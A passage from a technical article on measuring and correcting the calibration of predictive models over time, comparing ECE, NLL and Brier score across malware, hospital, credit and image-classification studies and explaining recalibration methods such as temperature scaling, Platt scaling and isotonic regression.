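For the temporal test, Li and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016, using about 130,000 apps in total. On newer apps, accuracy fell and NLL and the Brier score got worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to changes in Android and in the apps themselves. Most detectors remained highly confident about most apps, and the ensembles' advantage in accuracy faded after several months. The published curves for these months cover NLL and the Brier score but not ECE, so they don't show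 whether ECE also got worse.

The two measures disagree in the test mentioned earlier, in which Li and colleagues trained the detectors on older apps from the Drebin collection and applied them to apps from VirusShare, a malware repository. Temperature scaling cut DeepDrebin's NLL from 5.52 to 1.65, but its ECE rose slightly, from 0.359 to 0.363. Across all four networks, temperature scaling cut NLL by 25% to 70% and changed ECE by no more than 0.004.

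A simplified version of the test shows why the two measures can disagree. Suppose every app is malware, and the detector has a logit of 12 for the 64% it recognizes and −12 for the 36% it misses. A missed app gets a malware probability of about six in a million. The NLL is 0.36 × 12 = 4.32, and the ECE is 0.36, the share of missed apps. Dividing the logits by 4 raises the probability for missed apps to 0.047 and lowers it for recognized apps to 0.953. The loss on a missed app falls from 12 to 3.05, and the NLL falls to 1.13. But the gap for missed apps shrinks only from 1.00 to 0.95, and recognized apps now have a gap of 0.05. Since there are more recognized apps than missed ones, ECE rises slightly, to 0.373.

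Temperature scaling therefore made the errors less extreme without making the detector's probabilities reliable. A user might overestimate the improvement from NLL alone and would not see it at all from ECE alone.

Li and colleagues appear to have used base-2 logarithms for NLL, because detectors that an attack fooled on every app scored 33.22, which is −log₂ of 10⁻¹⁰. If so, DeepDrebin's NLL fell from 3.83 to 1.14 in natural logarithms, and a constant forecast of 0.5 would score 1 on their scale instead of 0.69. The percentage reductions are the same in either base. The estimated probability that DeepDrebin gave the correct class when it misclassified familiar apps would change from about one in a million to about one in 15,000.

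The VirusShare test is weak evidence of how time affects calibration. Its apps came from another source, and 97% of them were malware, compared with 12% in the Drebin collection. A change that large in the class frequencies would damage calibration even if all the apps dated from the same month.

In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested ten Android malware classifiers with monthly updates, and four configurations of a further method, over 30 months up to December 2024. They judged confidence by how well it ranked errors, not by ECE or NLL. The classifier with the best F1 score, a common measure of detection performance, never had the most reliable ranking at any monthly labelling budget. Temporal studies that report both ECE and NLL seem to be rare. Liu's covers only days. In Friesacher and colleagues'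 study of drug assays, model rankings by a binned calibration error were slightly less stable over time than rankings by log loss.

### Selecting by NLL

The main argument for NLL (log loss) is that it is a proper scoring rule, and that a model with no information cannot score well on it unless the outcome is nearly certain. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) recommends NLL over ECE as a primary measure, partly because NLL correlated more strongly with AUC. The average rank correlation was −0.50 for NLL and −0.22 for ECE (negative because lower NLL and ECE are better). But ECE correlated more strongly with accuracy, at −0.83 against −0.69. These correlations show that NLL also reflects ranking, but not that it measures calibration better.

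A serious objection to NLL is that it gives the most weight to extreme decision thresholds. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) examines which measures rank models by their average cost over a range of thresholds. NLL does so with a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$ on the threshold $c$, where the two error costs add up to 1, so a threshold of 1% gets about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. Schneider and colleagues call this weighting "pathological" because it is greatest where one kind of error costs almost nothing and a trivial policy would be good enough.

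This criticism is too strong for some uses. The weights are uniform on the log-odds scale, so thresholds between 1% and 10% get about as much weight as those between 10% and 50%. This weighting is reasonable for rare events with serious consequences, such as cancers or large frauds, but unsuitable for someone whose thresholds all lie near 50%.

Schneider and colleagues propose choosing weights that reflect the decisions people expect to make, which still gives a proper score. In a case study of a wind farm's electricity bids, the median rank correlation with the farm's payoff was 0.16 for their measures, −0.16 for NLL and −0.24 for ECE. This is weak evidence for classifiers, because the correlations varied widely between test samples and the models predicted a quantity rather than a class. Schneider and colleagues also report good agreement with payoffs in credit approval and peer-to-peer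 lending.

A calibration error that matters in practice can also add little to the total NLL. Model B predicts 260 events when 200 occur, but this error accounts for only 8% of its NLL. Reporting the calibration term and the average prediction alongside the total makes such errors easier to see.

### Selecting by ECE

The argument for ECE is strongest when people use the probability itself, as in pricing. Liu simulated an auction in which each bid equalled the predicted click probability times a fixed value per click. After recalibration, profit and ECE moved in opposite directions in 40 of 48 cases, and their changes had a correlation of −0.69. But the changes in profit were small, from −0.21% to +0.26%.

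Targeting ECE can reduce earnings, as the same simulation shows. Liu replaced each score with its bin's actual click rate on the test day, which makes the binned ECE zero by construction. The new scores earned less than the raw model in all 24 comparisons, because every case in a bin received the same bid. Model A is an extreme case of this problem because it puts everyone in a single bin.

Schneider and colleagues prove more generally that no weighting of decision thresholds makes ECE rank models by their average decision loss. The loss from a yes-or-no decision about a case depends on that case's prediction and outcome, whereas a prediction's effect on ECE also depends on the other cases in its bin.

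ECE also depends on accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) considers two language models with the same distribution of confidence when they are right, and the same distribution when they are wrong. If every bin is overconfident, the less accurate model has an ECE at least as high as the other's. Suppose both have an average confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong. With an accuracy of 80%, the average confidence is 0.93 and the ECE is 0.13. With an accuracy of 70%, the average confidence is 0.92 and the ECE is 0.22. The second model is more overconfident on average, but its higher ECE does not mean that its confidence is worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

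Despite these objections, ECE can still be useful as a limit rather than a target. Evaluators can set a maximum ECE before the test, allowing for the sample size, and choose the model with the lowest NLL among those that meet it. In the example, this rule excludes model A because C also meets the limit and has a lower NLL. The rule can still exclude a model like B, even though it needs only a simple correction.

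### Selecting after recalibration

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only after giving each model its best temperature. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on an error that fitting the temperature would remove. In one ImageNet experiment, they averaged an ensemble's predictions over altered copies of each photograph. The log-likelihood was worse than the plain ensemble's at the default temperature but better after temperature scaling.

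Recalibration can also change how model B ranks against a competitor. A perfectly calibrated competitor with an NLL of 0.270 would have a lower NLL than B before recalibration (0.281) but a higher one afterwards (0.259). In Liu's comparison on 29 October, recalibration changed the ranking by ECE. Logistic regression had the lower ECE before recalibration, but after a logistic fit on the previous evening's data, DeepFM's ECE was 0.0082 and logistic regression's was 0.0129, so DeepFM was then better on both measures.

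*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* gives a reason to expect ECE and negative log-likelihood to rank models differently on data from a later period. The raw ECE of its models was between 0.071 and 0.081. A diagnostic recalibration removed 64% to 93% of this error, but it used label information from the later period that a lender would not have had in time. According to the study, the reduction is consistent with a mismatch in both the default rate and the scale of the probabilities. The models' AUCs still differed, from 0.62 for random forests to 0.66 for the best model.

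Temperature scaling is often the wrong way to recalibrate models when comparing them on later years. The best temperature lowers model B's NLL only from 0.281 to 0.279, because B overestimates risk in both groups. A logistic fit with an intercept and a slope lowers it to 0.259. Ashukha and colleagues used test data from the same source as the training data, where a general shift in one direction is less likely.

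The NLL after recalibration also depends on where the labels come from. Ashukha and colleagues fit the temperature on test labels, using the two-halves procedure described earlier, and average the results over five random divisions to reduce noise. On a later year, this estimates how good the model could be with labels from that year, but an organisation will usually have only older labels. A fair test therefore reports the NLL twice, once after recalibration on labels that would have been available in time and once after recalibration on half of the test year. If a model does well only in the second case, its scores are informative but the planned recalibration is not good enough.

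Comparing models by NLL after recalibration may also measure little beyond accuracy. In Ashukha and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 after it. This is less of a concern with rare events. If no borrower has a default probability above 50%, all models that predict probabilities below 50% for every borrower have the same accuracy, but their recalibrated NLLs can still differ considerably.

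Whichever rule an organisation uses, it should apply that rule to data from after the training period. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) recommends several measures because calibration without shift only weakly predicts behaviour under shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) similarly found that once simulated clouds and other disturbances in satellite images became severe, the ranking of models on clean images did little to predict their ranking on the degraded ones. These disturbances were artificial and not changes over time, but the result suggests that it is risky to choose a model only by its score on the training years.

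### What to do when the measures conflict

A conflict between the two measures is worth checking before trying to resolve it, because it may not be real. Liu's test days had millions of cases, so intervals that held the trained model fixed excluded zero for 43 of 48 changes in ECE. Yet 25 of the 48 changes were within the variation between training seeds. Repeating the training is therefore as important as resampling the test cases. If a few confident errors explain the difference in NLL, they are worth inspecting individually, since they may come from wrong labels or a broken input.

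After that, the choice depends on how people will use the probabilities.

When decisions use one known threshold, the best measure is the loss from those decisions. In the table, a false alarm has a loss of $t$ and a missed event has a loss of $1-t$, so $t$ is the correct threshold.

| Model | Cost per 1,000 cases, $t=0.02$ | $t=0.07$ | $t=0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 56 | 100 |
| B | 16 | 56 | 40 |
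| C | 16 | 40 | 40 |
| C with five bad predictions | 21 | 40 | 40 |

At a threshold of 7%, B's predictions of 0.10 lead to treatment for all 800 low-risk cases, although their true risk is below the threshold. C avoids this even with its five bad predictions, so it is the better choice despite its higher NLL. At 2%, C's five bad predictions leave untreated five people who will have the event. At 50%, B's miscalibration does not change any treatment decisions.

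If a hospital needs only the total number of events for its budget, model A is better than model B, which predicts 30% too many. But suppose a lender loses 4,000 on each default and charges each borrower the expected loss. With model A, everyone pays 800, although the correct charges are 200 for low-risk borrowers and 3,200 for high-risk ones. Low-risk borrowers may then go to a competitor, leaving the lender with high-risk borrowers who pay far too little. Model B's charges of 400 and 3,600 are much closer. The lender should choose by NLL after recalibration, then check the average error within each price band and customer group.

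A tax office that can audit 500 people needs to know what share of the 500 highest-scoring people evaded tax. Schneider and colleagues prove that neither NLL nor ECE generally ranks models by this share, so the office should measure it directly. The same applies to malware analysts who can review a fixed number of apps per month.

If an organisation will recalibrate the model it chooses, it should compare the candidates after applying the recalibration it can carry out in practice, including any correction for label shift. A high ECE before recalibration is then no reason to reject a candidate.

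If the raw probabilities will be used without adjustment, it doesn't matter that B could be adjusted to become C. The comparison should use the raw NLL in each of several later years, along with a limit on ECE. Models that average several networks should be checked the same way, because averaging can lower NLL while raising ECE.

NLL is a reasonable default for a model whose uses are unknown or that many people will use with different thresholds. The Brier score is a useful second measure because it gives less weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. If model B has the lower NLL and model C, with its five bad predictions, has the lower Brier score, the choice depends on whether anyone will act on risks below about 5%.

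## Measured losses of calibration over the years

Several research groups have fitted models in one period and tested them on later years. In some hospital studies, the predicted event became rarer and the models overestimated its risk, though they ranked patients about as well as before. Some other medical models lost calibration and also ranked patients less well. When loan defaults became more common, models underestimated them. A few models kept most of their calibration.

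### Overestimation as events become rarer

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predict kidney injury during a hospital stay. They then tested the unchanged models on each of the next nine years. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the AUC stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

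Overestimation grew in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest (an average of many decision trees) and the neural network. The lower incidence cannot fully explain the drift, because under pure label shift every model that was calibrated in 2003 would have needed the same correction by 2012. That correction would have lowered each log-odds by 0.23, changing a predicted risk of 10% to 8.1%. Davis and colleagues link the lower incidence strongly to the growing overestimation, but they link the differences between methods to changes in how the predictors relate to the outcome. The patients had also become older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

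*Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018) repeats the comparison for deaths within 30 days, using models trained on 2006 admissions and tested on admissions from 2007 to 2013. Davis's thesis on both outcomes, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), reports the same general result for all the methods: ranking performance stayed stable, but calibration deteriorated.

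The calibration of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and the actual death rate was 4.1%. At the end, the predicted risk was 7.6% and the death rate was 2.8%, so the average prediction had risen from 1.4 times the actual rate to 2.7 times. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

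Label shift alone cannot explain these figures, because it would have lowered the average prediction, which instead rose by two percentage points. Patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, possibly because better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had made surgeons more willing to operate. In log-odds, the death rate fell by 0.39, but the gap between the average prediction and the death rate widened by about 0.72.

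*Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers a complete national series over 15 years, found a similar divergence. The in-hospital death rate among patients in their eighties halved, to 4.4% in the last year, while their average EuroSCORE remained high. One suggested reason is that patients had become fitter for their age, which would be concept shift.

Such an overestimate can make a poor hospital look good. EuroSCORE predicted a death rate of 7.6% for patients in the final year, so a hospital where 5% died would have appeared to do better than expected, even though its death rate was almost twice the actual average.

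Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, also measured the calibration intercept and slope. They analysed 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around the Polish region of Silesia between 2010 and 2020, divided into five consecutive periods of about 5,069 admissions each. They fitted a model of death in intensive care on the first period and tested it on the second, then fitted it on the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. Because they refitted the model before each test, the results show the loss of calibration only one period ahead.

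The slope stayed between 0.99 and 1.19 in the four tests, and the AUC between 0.752 and 0.795. In the last test, on admissions from November 2016 to January 2020, the intercept was −0.204, which means the odds of death for patients with the same characteristics had fallen by roughly a fifth. The model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, and 40.5% did. Its average prediction was close to the 44.2% death rate in its training data, so the recorded characteristics barely reflected the lower mortality.

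The stable slope is surprising because the associations between many individual characteristics and death had changed. Between the first and last periods, the odds ratio for cardiac arrest as the reason for admission rose from 2.58 to 4.00, and the odds ratio for cancer fell from 0.96 to 0.46. Associations differed significantly between periods for 22 of 48 characteristics taken one at a time, and for 15 of 37 in the full model. Liberski and colleagues explain that these changes partly cancel when a model adds many characteristics together. The ranking results support this explanation, since a model fitted on all five periods had an AUC only 0.004 to 0.008 higher in each test period than the model fitted without that period's data.

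The fall in mortality is itself uncertain for two reasons. First, the last period includes 756 patients with an outcome code whose meaning the researchers could not confirm. They reasonably counted these patients as survivors, since other fields record a discharge in good condition, but if about a quarter of them had died, the death rate would have matched the prediction. Second, the number of participating units fell from 29 in the first period to 15 in the last, so part of the change may reflect which hospitals remained in the registry.

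### Underestimation when defaults become more common

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* found the opposite error. Its models were trained on 134,804 loans that the online lender LendingClub issued in 2013 and tested on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate in the data rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. Ranking did not get worse. The AUC of logistic regression was 0.637 on held-back loans from 2013 and 0.653 on loans from 2016, and the two other kinds of model also did slightly better.

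The raw ECE, with ten equal-count bins, was between 0.071 and 0.081. This is close to the 0.077 difference between the two default rates, as expected if the models had continued to predict the 2013 rate. The study's diagnostic correction, which added one constant to each model's log-odds to match the 2016 default rate, lowered the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.029.

The random forests show why a test on later years also needs a score from the training period. Their calibration slope was 0.58 on held-back loans from 2013 and about 0.64 on the 2016 loans, so their predictions were too extreme from the beginning. The 2016 slope alone could be mistaken for a loss of calibration over time. The intercept, however, rose by about 0.57 in a fit that left the slope free. Pure label shift would have raised it by about 0.50 if the slope had been 1.

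The Brier score worsened by 0.047 to 0.049, but this is poor evidence of a loss of calibration, because a forecast that gave every loan the correct default rate for its year would also have worsened by 0.047.

Part of the rise in defaults may arise because the published data exclude loans that were still running, which can inflate the default rate of recent years. Suppose that 160 of 1,000 loans will eventually default, about the same share as in 2013. If 130 have already defaulted and 430 have been repaid early, the data contain 560 loans and show a default rate of 23%. A model that predicts 16% would be right about the full 1,000 loans, and raising its predictions would make the loans too expensive. The data don't include the length of each loan or the date its outcome was observed, so it is impossible to tell from them how much of the increase is real.

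### When ranking falls as well

A stable AUC is common in these studies but not guaranteed. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) trained neural networks on 2008–2010 data from intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital and tested them on data extending to 2017–2019. Four hours after admission, the networks predicted death within a week, a long stay, sepsis or the need for invasive ventilation.

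AUC fell most for sepsis prediction, by 0.090 by the last period, 2017–2019. The practical effect was smaller than this may suggest. If doctors acted on a predicted risk above 10% and 11 of 100 patients developed sepsis, the model would miss 4 of the 11 and raise 25 false alarms in the period it was trained on. In 2017–2019, it would miss 5 and raise 32.

The published 95% confidence interval for the drop in AUC, 0.080 to 0.101, is probably too narrow to describe the uncertainty about future patients. The test set contained 15% of each period's patients, so it included only about 114 sepsis cases from 2017–2019. The interval may mainly reflect differences among the 20 networks trained for each task.

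Guo and colleagues also examined whether networks could learn patterns that hold in every period, training them on data from 2008–2016 and testing them on data from 2017–2019. Some methods trained a network to make the distribution of its internal features more similar across periods. Another, *invariant risk minimization*, trained it to produce features for which the same final classifier works best in every period. A third approach gave more weight to the period with the largest errors. In a further experiment, the distribution-matching methods could also use data on up to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019, but not those patients' outcomes.

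None of these methods was clearly more robust than ordinary training on the same years. They made some networks slightly better and others slightly worse, and they did not reduce the shifts in predicted probabilities between periods. Stronger versions did not help either. Ordinary training on 2008–2016 instead of 2008–2010 helped more, raising AUC by up to 0.049.

Matching distributions across periods may harm calibration when the event rate changes. If sepsis becomes rarer, fewer patients should have the features typical of sepsis. A network that makes all periods look alike can erase this difference and keep predicting the old rate.

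Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, found that models trained on the records of English patients ranked later patients less accurately by risk and were less well calibrated on them. They used seven models for each of three diseases to predict the five-year risk of heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease. They trained the models on patients with prediction dates up to 2000 and tested them on patients with dates from 2000 to 2010. Every model's AUC fell as the time between the training and test dates grew.

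Calibration deteriorated most for heart failure, the condition whose incidence had changed most. Most recorded inputs other than blood pressure and smoking had changed little, so the researchers suspect that concept shift also contributed. A deep-learning model that processes each patient's medical history in order lost more of its ranking ability than the traditional risk scores did, but it still had the best ranking and calibration in the later years.

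How the study selected patients makes the change in incidence harder to interpret. The study counted someone who left the records after two years as a case if they had already developed heart failure, but excluded them otherwise. The measured event rate therefore depends partly on how many people leave early. The effect could be large, because such rules reduced the heart-failure data from about 3.0 million patients to 955,000.

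*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examines a risk score used in the US veterans' health system. It found that, with a cutoff at the 90th percentile of risk, correctly flagged patients fell from 1.8% to 1.4% of the total. If this cutoff selects the same share of patients each year, rescaling the probabilities does not change who is flagged. The decline would then have to come from worse ranking or rarer outcomes, and it is not direct evidence about calibration.

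### Models that kept most of their calibration

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, followed six frozen models at two German hospitals, with one model each for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at each hospital. They recalibrated every model on held-back training data before the tests. The training data ended in 2017 at a community hospital and in 2018 at a specialist heart and diabetes centre, and the tests covered the years from then until 2021. They found no significant differences in AUC between years and no clear upward trend in ECE for any of the models.

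Unlike the veterans' models, the kidney-injury model at the community hospital showed no shift in its calibration curves, although the incidence there rose from 14.6% in 2018 to 17.6% in 2021. This change of 0.23 in log-odds is as large as the fall among the veterans. The share of patients above the alert threshold also rose, from 22.4% to 26.6%, so the model's predictions seem to have risen with the incidence. This would happen under covariate shift if its predictions were roughly right for each kind of patient.

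The sepsis model at the same hospital did less well than its ECE suggests. The incidence of sepsis was 1.7% in both 2018 and 2021, but the share of patients with an alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%, which means more false alarms. The alert threshold was a predicted risk of only 2.67%, so small errors could greatly change the number of alerts. If the predictions for a tenth of the patients were one percentage point too high, the ECE would rise by only 0.001. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the increase in alerts is probably related to patient records containing more observations in later years. Even so, the models' usefulness at the relevant thresholds, measured by weighing correct alerts against false ones, did not change significantly.

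The calibration curves for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital also moved away from the diagonal at higher probabilities. To test whether rare events or small samples had caused this, the researchers reduced the size of the kidney injury dataset and the incidence of injury in it, but saw no similar shift. They suspect the labels were the cause, because the kidney injury labels followed fixed diagnostic criteria based on laboratory values, while the sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge codes, which can change with a hospital's coding practice.

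### Image classifiers and harder years

In yearly tests of image classifiers, later images may be harder for any model to classify, so a fall in accuracy need not mean that an older model has become outdated. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, give the example of the yearbook portraits from *Wild-Time*, where the internal features of male and female portraits overlap more in later decades.

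An older model can be compared with a newer one by dividing its accuracy in a test year by the accuracy of a model trained on that year. If the older model is right 72% of the time and the new one 80%, the ratio is 0.90. On satellite images of land use from different years, a network that had been updated up to a given year kept a ratio of at least 0.6 for about five more years on average. This is a lenient threshold, because an older model with 36% accuracy would meet it if the new model reached 60%.

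These ratios measure accuracy, not changes in calibration, but the comparison with a newly trained model can be adapted to NLL. Both models score the same held-out cases from the test year, and the analyst subtracts the new model's NLL from the older one's. This removes much of the effect of a harder year if the new model has enough training data. The credit study made the same kind of comparison with AUC. Models trained on 2016 loans scored only 0.008 to 0.016 higher than the 2013 models, so retraining improved ranking only slightly.

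### The losses on a common scale

The studies report different measures, but an average prediction $\bar p$ and an event rate $\bar c$ are enough to calculate a minimum calibration loss for both ECE and NLL. ECE is at least the absolute difference between $\bar p$ and $\bar c$. The calibration term of NLL is at least the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(\bar c\,\|\,\bar p)$. The divergence is convex, so averaging the predictions and frequencies before computing it cannot increase it.

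| Test | Event rate | Average prediction | Minimum ECE | Minimum calibration term of NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE, start of the study | 4.1% | 5.6% | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| EuroSCORE, end of the study | 2.8% | 7.6% | 0.048 | 0.021 |
| Silesian intensive care, last period | 40.5% | 44.4% | 0.039 | 0.003 |
| LendingClub loans from 2016 | 23.3% | 15.6% (assumed) | 0.077 | 0.020 |

The last row assumes that the average prediction stayed at the 2013 default rate, which fits the measured ECE.

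EuroSCORE's final error and the Silesian error have similar minimum ECEs, but EuroSCORE's minimum effect on NLL is about seven times as large because it predicts a much rarer event. A forecast of 2.8% for every heart patient would have had an NLL of 0.128, so EuroSCORE's overestimation added at least a sixth of that. For the loans, the corresponding share is about 4%, despite the larger ECE.

In all three settings, the error moved in the direction expected from the change in the event rate, but not always by the expected amount. The change in the default rate accounts for most of the shift in log-odds for the loans. The change in the event rate accounts for about three quarters of the shift in Silesia (−0.15 of −0.20) and little more than half of the widening gap for EuroSCORE. The event rate also changed for the German kidney-injury model, but that model apparently needed no correction,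 so a changed event rate may not always mean that a model needs correcting.

### How far the evidence reaches

These results come from a few places and are not all independent. The models for kidney injury and for death within 30 days used data from the same veterans' hospitals. The Boston study covers one hospital, the Silesian study one region and the credit study one lender. The results support the claim that a model can lose calibration while still ranking cases as well as before, but they are too few to estimate how fast a typical model loses calibration.

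Changes in how people record outcomes can also make a model appear miscalibrated. At the German specialist hospital, the recorded incidence of delirium rose while staff were making extensive efforts to recognize and treat it. A model trained on the earlier labels would have appeared to underestimate the risk even if delirium had not become more common. The researchers therefore discarded that hospital's data from before 2017, which left a shorter period in which to observe drift.

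Stability is harder to establish when there are few events. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome class. The Boston test for sepsis barely meets it. The German community hospital had about 190,000 cases over 13 years, with roughly 220 cases of sepsis a year if they were evenly spread. In Silesia, by contrast, the gap of 3.9 percentage points in the last period is more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The lack of a clear trend in ECE at the German hospitals is weaker evidence, because a moderate loss of calibration for sepsis or delirium could easily have gone unnoticed.

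## Recalibration with recent labelled data

Many models tested on later years still ranked cases well, but gave nearly everyone a predicted risk that was too high or too low. An organisation that has collected outcomes since training can often correct this by recalibrating the model on them. How well this works depends on the shape of the recalibration map and the age of the outcomes.

### What each map can change

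In the table, $L$ is the model's log-odds for a single event. With $K$ classes, $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$.

| Map | New value | Fitted numbers | Can repair | Cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | $L+b$ | 1 | Odds too high or too low by the same factor for everyone | Probabilities too extreme or too close together |
| Temperature scaling | $z_k/T$ | 1 | Probabilities too extreme or too close together | A changed event rate |
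| Platt scaling | $aL+b$ | 2 | Both of these errors | Bends in the calibration curve |
| Temperature with class biases | $z_k/T+b_k$ | $K$ | Wrong spread and changed class frequencies | Bends |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step function | Depends on the data | Bends of any shape | Scores in the wrong order |
| Histogram binning | The observed frequency in each of $B$ bins | $B$ | Bends, and bins in the wrong order | Differences within a bin |
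| Venn-Abers | Two isotonic fits for each new case | Depends on the data | The same errors as isotonic regression | Scores in the wrong order |

None of these maps can separate cases that have the same outputs but different risks.

### Intercept, slope and temperature

An intercept-only correction adds $b$ to every log-odds, which multiplies everyone's odds by $e^b$. The analyst chooses the $b$ with the lowest NLL on the recent cases. At that point the derivative of the NLL is zero:

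$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)=0,$$

where $p_i$ is the new probability and $y_i$ the outcome. The average prediction therefore equals the event rate in the recent cases. For a previously calibrated model, label shift requires nothing more.

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, also fits a slope:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(aL+b)}}.$$

Platt scaling uses the same logistic fit that gives the calibration slope, but applies it to change the predictions. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, point out that a negative slope can make sense if the scores now rank cases in reverse order. The fitted slope satisfies $\sum_i L_i(p_i-y_i)=0$, where each error, the recalibrated probability $p_i$ minus the label $y_i$, is weighted by the model's original log-odds $L_i$.

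Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $a=1/T$ and no intercept. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to a calibration test that David Cox published in 1958. It became the standard method for neural networks after Guo and colleagues concluded in 2017 that it was the simplest and fastest of the methods they tried, and often the most effective. They were mainly concerned with overconfidence, which a single temperature can reduce.

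A changed event rate is a different problem. Fitting the temperature enforces only the second condition, so the average prediction can stay wrong. In the earlier example of label shift, the event rate fell from 20% to 10% and the correct odds fell to 0.444 times the old ones:

| Frozen score | Correct probability now | Temperature that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | None |
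| 0.80 | 0.64 | 2.4 |

Dividing the logits by a temperature moves them all toward zero or all away from it. A temperature of 0.63 corrects the lowest score but raises a score of 0.80 to 0.90, when it should fall to 0.64. A score of 0.50 has a logit of zero, so no temperature changes it.

If every score is below 0.50, as is common with rare events, all the logits are negative, so temperature scaling moves them in the same direction. It can then correct the average score, but it moves the lowest scores too far. For example, a temperature of 0.63 lowers a score of 0.05 to 0.009, when the correct value is 0.023.

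*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) gives an example of this limit. Its system predicts every five minutes whether a heart patient in intensive care will deteriorate within 12 hours. The outcome is positive for 4.4% of the five-minute periods. Two of the system's three models are neural networks, trained with each positive case weighted about 22 times as heavily as a negative one. This weighting adds roughly ln 22, or 3.1, to the log-odds, so a patient with a true risk of 4.4% gets a prediction of about 50%, which no temperature can change. After temperature scaling, the two networks still had ECEs of 0.334 and 0.372.

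The full system nevertheless had an ECE of 0.001 on held-out patients. Boulanger credits this mainly to averaging the three models. The intercept in the logistic regression that combines them probably matters more, because averaging alone cannot remove an error that both networks make in the same direction. The software can now also fit an intercept for each network.

### More than two classes

With several classes, each class has its own bias instead of a single shared intercept. After label shift, the right bias for a class is the logarithm of the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. Suppose the share of humans in a stream of pictures rises from 10% to 30%, while frogs and cats each fall from 45% to 35%. The biases are 1.10 for humans and −0.25 for the other two. They change a picture's probabilities from 0.67 for frog, 0.24 for cat and 0.09 for human to 0.53, 0.19 and 0.28.

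Fitting a temperature along with the biases also corrects the spread. The temperature and the $K$ biases have only $K$ free parameters in total, because adding the same constant to every bias doesn't change the predicted probabilities. The more general *matrix scaling* multiplies the logits by a fitted $K\times K$ matrix before adding the biases, which takes 110 parameters for 10 classes and 10,100 for 100. A few hundred recent labels are not enough to fit these without strong regularization, meaning a penalty that keeps the parameters from straying too far.

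Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear map of this kind that never changes which class has the highest probability. They recommend it over matrix scaling for very accurate classifiers because it cannot reduce accuracy. Keeping every predicted class can be a disadvantage on data from later years. If humans have become three times as common, the most probable class has changed for some pictures, and a map that keeps every old label will get more of them wrong. The same theorem implies that unequal class biases must change the predicted class for some logits.

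Temperature scaling can also overfit very small samples, even though it has only one parameter. If the model classifies every recent case correctly, lowering the temperature always improves the NLL, so the best fit is a temperature of zero and every prediction becomes 0 or 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not allowing temperatures below 1, or adding slight regularization. Fitting an intercept causes a similar problem when none of the recent cases had the event, because the fit pushes every probability to zero.

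### Isotonic regression, Venn-Abers predictors and bins

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the recent cases by score and starts with each case's own outcome, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no value is higher than the next. If five sorted cases have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

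Isotonic regression is least reliable at the ends of the scale. A new case with a score above all five scores would get a probability of 1, and its NLL would be infinite if the event did not happen. Even large samples have few cases with very high scores. In Boulanger's tests, isotonic regression raised the average prediction at the top of the scale to 0.938, where the observed frequency was 0.808.

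Venn-Abers predictors reduce this overconfidence by adding the new case to the recent ones and fitting isotonic regression twice. The first fit assumes that the new case will not have the event, and the second assumes that it will. For a new case above the other five, the first fit averages the last three outcomes (1, 1 and 0) and gives $p_0=0.67$. The second gives $p_1=1$. A common way to combine them is

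$$p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1},$$

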